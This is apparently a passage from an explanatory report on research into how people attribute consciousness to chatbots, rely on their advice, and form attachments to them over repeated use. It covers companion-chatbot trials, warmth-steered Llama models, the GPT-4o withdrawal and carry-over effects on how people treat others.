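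Viewers of the companion video could also have guessed which answers it supported. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, so people were not just repeating its claims, but they may still have adopted its general attitude for the rest of the survey. In August 2025, the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new people and ten of the capacities, and the companion video again raised the ratings.

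The machine video, which explained how a model works, did not detectably lower ratings of mental capacities compared with no video. The three-factor theory of anthropomorphism would suggest a larger effect. However, the emotional ratings were already too low to fall much, and a few minutes of explanation may not be enough to change a habit of thought. Colombatto and Fleming found that people more familiar with ChatGPT were more likely to think it conscious, though people can be familiar with it without knowing how it works.

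Cognitive ratings were lower in the second experiment than in the first (5.22 versus 5.58), while emotional ratings hardly changed. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have become more familiar with the technology over the nine months between experiments. The fall could also reflect a difference between the two groups of participants, because the first experiment excluded people who reported knowing a lot about AI, while the second excluded people who used language models more than twice a week.

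Participants in both experiments came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) found substantial differences between a Prolific sample and a nationally representative one, even though the two were similar in age and sex. The ratings may therefore be too high or too low for Americans in general. The comparison between videos is more reliable because participants were randomly assigned to them.

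### Text that seems conscious

A model's own words can also make it seem conscious. According to *AI models as consciousness attributors*, Kang and colleagues (2025) found that self-reflection and emotional expression in a model's text contributed more to this impression than apparent knowledge did. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* gives "I might be wrong" as an example of self-reflection and adds that references to the model's own life also had an effect.

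That example poses a problem for developers, who want a model to admit when an answer is uncertain. Admitting doubt may make the model seem more conscious, as a disclaimer about being an AI can. Developers could remove invented memories without making a model less useful, but they could not remove expressions of doubt as easily.

Kang and colleagues also found that the same feature made text seem more conscious to some people and less conscious to others. A feature could therefore have strong effects in opposite directions that average out to near zero. For example, some readers may take "I feel sad" as a sign of feeling, while others, who know that models learn from human writing, may take it as imitation. If so, no single writing style would make a chatbot seem equally mindless to everyone.

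People may also infer a mind from what an AI can do. Most of the public in Dreksler's survey thought that an AI would need subjective experience to perform at a human level as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. There was no task on the list for which a majority of AI researchers thought this. Someone who holds the public's view and then finds a chatbot as helpful as a therapist has to conclude either that the chatbot has experiences or that therapy does not require them. The survey cannot show which conclusion people would choose.

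### Whether belief predicts behaviour

According to the University of Waterloo, Colombatto and Fleming suggested in 2024 that believing in AI consciousness could strengthen people's bonds with AI and increase their trust in it. They tested the claim about trust in a 2025 experiment with the philosopher Jonathan Birch, in which people rated a language model's mental capacities and received advice from it. People who considered the model more intelligent took more of its advice, but those who considered it more conscious did not, a difference reported in *The Embodied Hijack*.

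This is a sensible way to treat an adviser, because intelligence makes advice more likely to be right and a capacity for pain does not. Chen's first experiment fits this too. People trusted a model's output less after the companion video (4.31 out of 7) than after the tool video (4.77), even though the companion video made models seem to have more of a mind.

In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues measured attributions and reliance in the same people. Participants read an answer from a fictional language model called Theta to each of eight difficult factual questions, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach, and then gave their own answer. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. The researchers measured reliance by counting how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

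Participants agreed with Theta about 75% of the time, and the video they had watched made no significant difference overall. People who attributed more cognitive capacities to language models agreed with Theta more often. Each extra point on the seven-point scale raised the odds of agreement by about 18%, equivalent to a rise in the agreement rate from 75% to 78%. The emotional ratings did not significantly predict agreement.

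These attributions may still affect reliance, even though the videos had no overall effect on it. In the first experiment, the companion video raised cognitive ratings by about half a point. If the correlation is causal, that should raise agreement by about 1.5 percentage points. The companion group did agree with Theta more often than the others by about that amount, but the experiment was too small to distinguish this difference from chance. Causation may also run the other way, because some people rated the capacities after using Theta and may have given higher ratings if its answers had impressed them.

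The result for emotional capacities is hard to interpret because the name is misleading. The "emotional" items in this experiment were about free will, thoughts, intentions, beliefs and self-awareness. No item was directly about whether a language model could feel anything, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who think a chatbot can suffer.

The machine video seems to have changed people's behaviour without changing their beliefs about minds. Its viewers accepted 57% of Theta's self-contradictory answers, compared with 62% across all groups. The video may have reminded them that fluent text can be wrong, which could make them more careful whatever they believed about minds.

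### The missing link to social responses

Taking a chatbot's advice is not a social response, since people also rely on encyclopedias. To test the Media Equation, researchers need to measure whether people believe a chatbot has experiences and whether those same people respond to it socially, such as by being polite. There is little evidence of this kind. People who borrowed the robot Cozmo came to see it as more humanlike without becoming more considerate towards it, but seeing a robot as humanlike is different from believing it has experiences.

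YouGov asked 3,516 US adults whether people should be polite to chatbots, for example by saying "please" and "thank you", on the same day that it asked about future consciousness. If the same people answered both questions, comparing their answers would be a simple first test of whether the two views are related. The test would be limited, because someone can approve of politeness to chatbots without practising it.

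Dreksler's survey gives an indirect reason to doubt that belief in chatbot minds explains most courtesy toward them. The median member of the public would need to be 67% confident that an AI had subjective experience before giving it any moral consideration, but people typically gave existing systems only a 5% chance of having it. However, typing "thanks" takes almost no effort, so a cautious person might do it even if they saw only a small chance that a chatbot has feelings.

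A stronger test would record how people address a chatbot for a week and then ask whether they think it has experiences. Asking first could change how they write by making them think about the question. If people thank the chatbot mindlessly, those who think it has experiences should thank it about as often as those who don't. If they thank it much more often, ordinary consideration for something that might have feelings becomes a better explanation. The researchers would also need a second group who answered the question months earlier, because people who have just been polite for a week may infer that they must think the chatbot has feelings.

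The test should include requests for comfort as well as practical tasks. In Rubin's experiments, the label mattered most for replies that expressed shared feeling and care. Whether people believe a chatbot has experiences may therefore affect how much its sympathy comforts them, even if it doesn't affect whether they take its advice.

### Why attributions are not evidence about the model

*AI models as consciousness attributors* distinguishes the question of whether a system is conscious from the question of whether people think it is, and why. Surveys and experiments on users answer the second question. They can help developers predict which phrases will make people see a mind, and help researchers find users who may worry about a chatbot's welfare. But the features that persuade people may not be the ones that would make a system conscious.

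In Chen's experiments, a five-minute video changed how much of a mind people saw in language models, although the models stayed the same. So these ratings are not, on their own, a reliable measure of what is inside a model.

When people say they have feelings, that is reasonable evidence that they do, because they have brains and bodies like the listener's and learned the words in similar situations. A language model learned the same words from text. It could produce "I'm anxious about this" because people often write such things, whether or not it has any experiences. In 2022, a Google engineer said that the company's conversational system LaMDA was sentient, because it seemed able to discuss emotions, morality and self-awareness. Google and the scientific community rejected this claim, according to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*. The engineer's technical expertise didn't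 solve the problem, because the evidence was still what the system said in conversation.

*Three frameworks for AI mentality* explains that we can often predict what ChatGPT will write by treating it as a helpful, honest assistant with beliefs and goals. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that this kind of prediction works for people because beliefs and desires really exist in their brains. If it works equally well for a chatbot, perhaps the chatbot has them too.

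One difficulty with inferring a mind from successful prediction is that the same method works when a chatbot plays a character. If a user asks it to play a pirate, anyone can predict its replies by assuming that it loves treasure, but few would conclude that it does. Someone defending the inference could answer that the model must internally keep track of what a pirate would want, and that this already resembles a belief. That may be right, but it would support attributing only beliefs and goals to the model. Successful prediction gives no direct reason to think that the model feels anything.

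Neither Colombatto and Fleming's 67% for ChatGPT nor the 5% median in Dreksler's survey for the models of 2024 shows whether these systems had experiences. To find out, researchers would have to examine how a model works in light of a theory of consciousness, and experts disagree about which theory is right. When Dreksler and colleagues asked how likely it was that we could tell if an AI had subjective experience, the median answer from both the public and AI researchers was 60%.

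## How social responses change with repeated use

Most of the experiments described so far lasted a single session, so they cannot show how people treat a chatbot they have used every day for a month. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026), in *The User-In-Context Framework*, note that the Stanford studies had the same limit. They think this limit matters more now, because a chatbot with memory adapts to its user. By the five-hundredth conversation, the user is responding to a chatbot that their earlier messages helped shape.

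If Heyselaar is right that people respond socially to machines only while the machines are new, these responses should fade within weeks or months. The research method behind CASA leads to the opposite prediction. People tend to grow closer to those they talk to regularly, so regular conversation with a chatbot should lead to attachment, an emotional bond that makes people want to return to the chatbot and feel distress at losing it.

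### A baseline from before language models

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, describe two earlier studies with contrasting results. In 2021, Croes and Antheunis asked 118 people to get acquainted with Mitsuku, a scripted chatbot, in seven five-minute conversations over three weeks. People liked it less and disclosed less to it over time, and at the end they did not consider it a friend. Skjuve and others followed 28 new users of the companion chatbot Replika for 12 weeks, and the users described relationships that deepened gradually, much as friendships do.

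The first result fits the novelty explanation, but people could also tire of a scripted chatbot because it becomes repetitive. The participants also differed, since Croes and Antheunis told people to talk to Mitsuku, while the Replika users had already chosen to use a companion chatbot. Self-selection affects most later research too, because people who choose to talk to a chatbot for months are unlikely to be typical.

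### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, practical topics or no set topic. None of these conditions significantly affected loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use of the chatbot.

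*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that the researchers recruited 2,539 people and 981 finished the study, a dropout rate of 61%. If people who disliked the chatbot were more likely to leave, those who stayed would seem more attached to it than average. Participants were less lonely and socialised less at the end of the month, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so either change might have happened anyway.

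Phang and colleagues, who worked on the same trial, report more favourable results for the voices. After adjusting for how long people used ChatGPT, they found that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users. This adjustment is risky because a voice can itself affect how long people talk. The engaging voice with no set topic was the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users. People who spent the same amount of time on different versions may therefore be different kinds of people.

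### Heavy users

Most participants used ChatGPT for little more than the required 140 minutes over the month, but a few used it far more. Whichever version they had, those who used it more reported less contact with other people, more dependence and more problematic use by the end. Participants chose how much to use it beyond the minimum, so the trial can't show that the extra use caused these outcomes. People who began the study lonelier also had more emotional conversations with ChatGPT, which suggests that some of the difference between heavier and lighter users existed from the start.

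Phang and colleagues also examined ordinary use of ChatGPT. They followed about 6,000 people who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of its Advanced Voice Mode on at least one day. They used automated classifiers to search these people's conversations for signs such as affection, requests for support and pet names. Most users showed most of these signs in fewer than 1% of their conversations, or never. The top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a small number of people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

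Over the following weeks, the signs generally became less frequent or stayed level, but a small group of users showed them increasingly often. Novelty may therefore explain the responses of many heavy users, and attachment those of a few. However, people entered the study on an unusually busy day. If that day was also unusually emotional, some decline would be expected as they returned to normal. The researchers also knew too little about users' lives to tell whether a rise was caused by the chatbot or by something else, such as a bereavement.

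The same paper gives an example of how people's choice of a system can be mistaken for an effect of the system. In ordinary use, most of the emotional signs were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. But in the trial, where the researchers assigned people to text or voice, ChatGPT's own messages showed emotional signs more often in text than in either voice. The large difference in ordinary use was probably due more to who uses voice, and for what, than to the voice itself.

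### A companion chatbot compared with word games

Guingrich and Graziano's own trial, unlike the ChatGPT trial, had a control group. They randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games, such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. The 155 who finished did their task on more than six days a week on average. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they said the activity had affected their relationships. Replika users reported a stronger wish for company after one week (1.95 versus 1.46 out of 5) and after two, but this difference had disappeared by the end.

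The researchers think the averages obscure a process that depends on anthropomorphism, or how humanlike people perceive the chatbot to be. People who wanted company more at the start saw Replika as more humanlike (a correlation of 0.40), and those who saw it as more humanlike said it had affected their social lives more (0.52). Anthropomorphism statistically accounted for about 57% of the link between wanting company and reporting an effect. Most reported effects were positive.

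The researchers randomised which activity people did, not how humanlike they found it, so this evidence is weaker than the word "randomized" in the title suggests. Someone who enjoys Replika may rate both its humanlikeness and its social effects highly. Even among people playing word games, those who saw the games as more humanlike reported larger effects on their social lives (0.33), and it seems unlikely that the games' apparent humanlikeness caused those effects. Anthropomorphism also did not predict scores on a separate measure of social health.

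The trial's results also fit poorly with the three-factor theory, which says that lonely people anthropomorphise more. Loneliness at the start had almost no relationship (0.03) with how humanlike people found Replika, but wanting company was related to it. The motive for anthropomorphising may therefore be an active wish to connect, which some lonely people have lost.

Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika users who answered a follow-up survey had used it again, compared with 62% of the word-game players. Only six of the 65 Replika users were still using it. Three weeks did not create a habit for most people assigned to the companion chatbot, although a free word game with a new puzzle every day is a demanding comparison. In a smaller trial, reported in Chandra and colleagues' *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, 89 people encouraged to use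 chatbots for emotional conversations became more attached to them over five weeks, but not more dependent.

### When liking falls and attachment grows

The most informative trial varied the chatbot's behaviour and measured how users behaved. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) trained a set of numbers that made a model's replies more relationship-seeking when added to its internal calculations, and less so when subtracted. A relationship-seeking reply might joke, express emotion, claim a lived experience or show an interest in the user's life. The researchers used this method to make five versions of the open model Llama 3.1, ranging from cold and formal to very warm.

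The researchers recruited 2,028 adults representative of the British population, gave each person one version of the model, and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly varied whether people discussed personal matters or politics, and whether the model could access earlier conversations. Only 11% dropped out. The table compares the warmer versions with the colder ones on 100-point scales.

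| Rating | Warmer minus colder versions | Change during the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | Gap fell from 11 points to 4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 | Gap stayed about the same |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with warmer versions |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with warmer versions |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | No clear change after the first week |
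| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | Measured before and after |

Each prediction fit some of the responses. The warm versions became less engaging with familiarity, as the novelty explanation predicts, while people slowly came to like the cold ones more. But people also grew sadder about conversations ending, as the attachment prediction suggests. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a split between liking and wanting, a pattern known from research on addiction.

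The growth in sadness is hard to interpret because most of it came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access to the model, and it also happened with the cold versions. Some participants may have been sorry to lose a routine. Sadness rose only slightly faster with the warm versions, and the difference was barely significant (p = 0.045). The evidence that a warm manner increases attachment is much stronger than the evidence that it makes attachment grow with repeated use.

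Giving the model access to earlier conversations made almost no difference to most measures of attachment, though it did make the model seem about three points more like a friend. People noticed when the model remembered them, rating its memory 83.6 out of 100 with access and 33.0 without. A month of short conversations may be too little for a shared history to matter, but this result counts against the idea that memory is what turns a courteous exchange into a bond.

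Engagement and attachment peaked with the moderately warm version and were lower with the warmest one. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to this peak. They also point out that developers usually train models on people's preferences in single conversations, when warmth appeals most.

At the end of the month, participants could spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. Saying goodbye takes time and gains them nothing, so it is better evidence of a social response than a rating. In a separate study of 1,506 people who had talked to the model only once, the odds of a goodbye were half as high, a rate of roughly 28%. If people said goodbye only because the model was new, the single-session group should have done it more.

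The comparison is not conclusive, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies. A farewell also makes more sense after 20 conversations than after one, even to someone who feels no bond. The warm versions did not receive significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones overall, because the coldest version also received many, which seem to reflect politeness more than affection.

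Kirk and colleagues also classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because, over a month, their ratings of how much they liked the model fell while their ratings of sadness about losing it rose. They estimated that one more person would fit this profile for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one. "Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern, which doesn't show that people neglected work or friends. The warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

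After a month with a warm version of a chatbot, people were more inclined to think that AI systems really are conscious (by 4.9 points), although most still thought they were not. A single conversation had no such effect, so one-session studies may underestimate how much a chatbot's manner can change what people believe about its mind.

### Loneliness and the choice to use a chatbot

A two-week study suggests that talking to a chatbot every day does not ease loneliness as talking to a person does, so chatbots may not work as social partners in every respect. Ruo-Ning Li and others had 296 first-semester students text a randomly chosen fellow student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write one sentence in a journal every day, as UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by about 9% according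 to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

Texting a fellow student differs from using a chatbot in more than whether the partner is human, because the student might become a real friend. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports an experiment in which companions did relieve loneliness. The results may differ because relief soon after a conversation doesn't necessarily build up over weeks. In Kirk's trial, talking to a warm model improved people's mood immediately afterwards, but this benefit shrank over the month, and the conversations did not improve their general well-being.

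Studies lasting a year have had to observe what people choose to do. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. People who increased their social use of chatbots later felt more emotionally isolated, as measured by a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict later connection. Folk and Dunn call the analysis exploratory, and because the direction of the result depends on the measure, it is not a firm basis for saying that chatbots cause loneliness.

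*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to fictional characters and other personas, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. A quarter of the 439 had stopped using it. Among the 331 who continued, the share who described some companionship in their use rose from 52% to 66%. This suggests growing attachment among the users who stayed, but the comparison excludes anyone who had lost interest and left.

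People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to continue, and continued use was associated with very slightly lower well-being. Through continued use, an initial intensity one standard deviation above average predicted well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the link between continued use and lower well-being to spending less time with other people in person. But they measured time with people and current chatbot use in the same survey, so people may equally have turned to Character.AI because they had less company.

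Researchers can reduce this problem by matching users with similar non-users, as a Finnish study of Replika users on Reddit did. According to HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, users' posts came to contain more signs of loneliness and depression than non-users' posts. Yet in interviews for the same research, users often said they had turned to a companion during grief or after a breakup. Matching people on their earlier posts can't fully account for such events if they happened shortly before someone downloaded the app.

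### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Some ChatGPT users showed attachment to a model in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default. They protested under the hashtag #keep4o, describing GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist and its successors as "cold" and "soulless". According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users, then ended developers' access to it in February 2026.

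Some of the protesters were almost certainly grieving. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who compared the old model to a close friend and wrote, "I cried all morning." A user quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) said of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." The app and its name had not changed, so this user seems to have been attached to a particular way of replying. Stanford participants similarly identified a computer by its voice, not by the machine the voice came from.

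A chatbot losing its memory of a user can have a similar effect. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) quotes someone whose AI no longer remembered them after they got a new phone, and classifies the reaction as emotional dependence. Losing this memory may matter more to people than having it did to Kirk's participants.

The protests can't show how common such attachment is, because only people who cared wrote about it. Not everyone who complained felt bereaved, and some of the comments in *The GPT-4o Shock* are about weaker reasoning and uneven performance, which would annoy the user of any product. Even the language of loss doesn't prove social attachment, since people also say that a redesigned café has lost its soul. It is also unclear from the protests whether months of use created the attachment or whether people who already needed support had settled on the model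 that offered it most warmly. In a survey of 4,076 ChatGPT users in November 2024, before the withdrawal, Phang and colleagues found that heavy users were only slightly more distressed than others by changes to a model's voice or personality, and that only a minority of either group considered ChatGPT a friend.

### Carry-over to other people

Parents sometimes worry that a child who barks orders at a voice assistant will do the same to people. Guingrich and Graziano propose that people who see a chatbot as humanlike use the same social skills with it as with each other, and so may be practising habits that they later use with people.

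In *How Human is AI?*, Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) tested the short-term version. They told American supervisors to praise ChatGPT, blame it, get angry with it or stay neutral while working on two tasks. The supervisors then wrote an email to an imaginary subordinate, Jamie, who had admitted forgetting a critical testing step for a recently released product. To catch anyone who pasted the task into a chatbot, the researchers hid a white-text instruction to use the word "oblivious" and excluded 19 emails that contained it.

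In the remaining 151 emails, people who had blamed ChatGPT expressed more negative emotion than people who had praised it (average ratings of 2.21 and 1.38). They also sounded more hostile and disappointed. This is evidence of carry-over, but the cause may not be social. After several minutes of writing reproaches, people have reproachful phrases fresh in mind and may be in a worse mood, and the same might happen if they had written them in a diary. The researchers also told participants what tone to take, so the experiment does not show what happens when people choose how to address a chatbot.

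People can also keep using a chatbot's vocabulary after the interaction ends. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024) reports an experiment in which people who had heard an AI use particular words were 16% more likely to use them in later conversation with other people, without the AI. The effect remained when the researchers excluded remarks that mentioned the AI. Priming could explain both this effect and why users pick up ChatGPT's function words.

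Watching a humanlike machine, without interacting with it, might also affect how people treat each other. Guingrich and Graziano describe an experiment in which people watched a video of a robot either dancing or moving objects. Those who saw it dance were afterwards more willing to accept inhumane treatment of service workers. If that result holds up, the greater danger is that seeing human qualities in a machine makes those qualities seem less special in people, rather than that people learn bad manners from machines.

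Few users have a habit of abuse to carry over. In the logs of conversations with Claude, users were seldom rude, and most conversations were neither rude nor courteous. The neutral group in the email experiment came closest to this usual way of writing, and Bernays and colleagues report no significant difference between its emails to Jamie and those of any other group.
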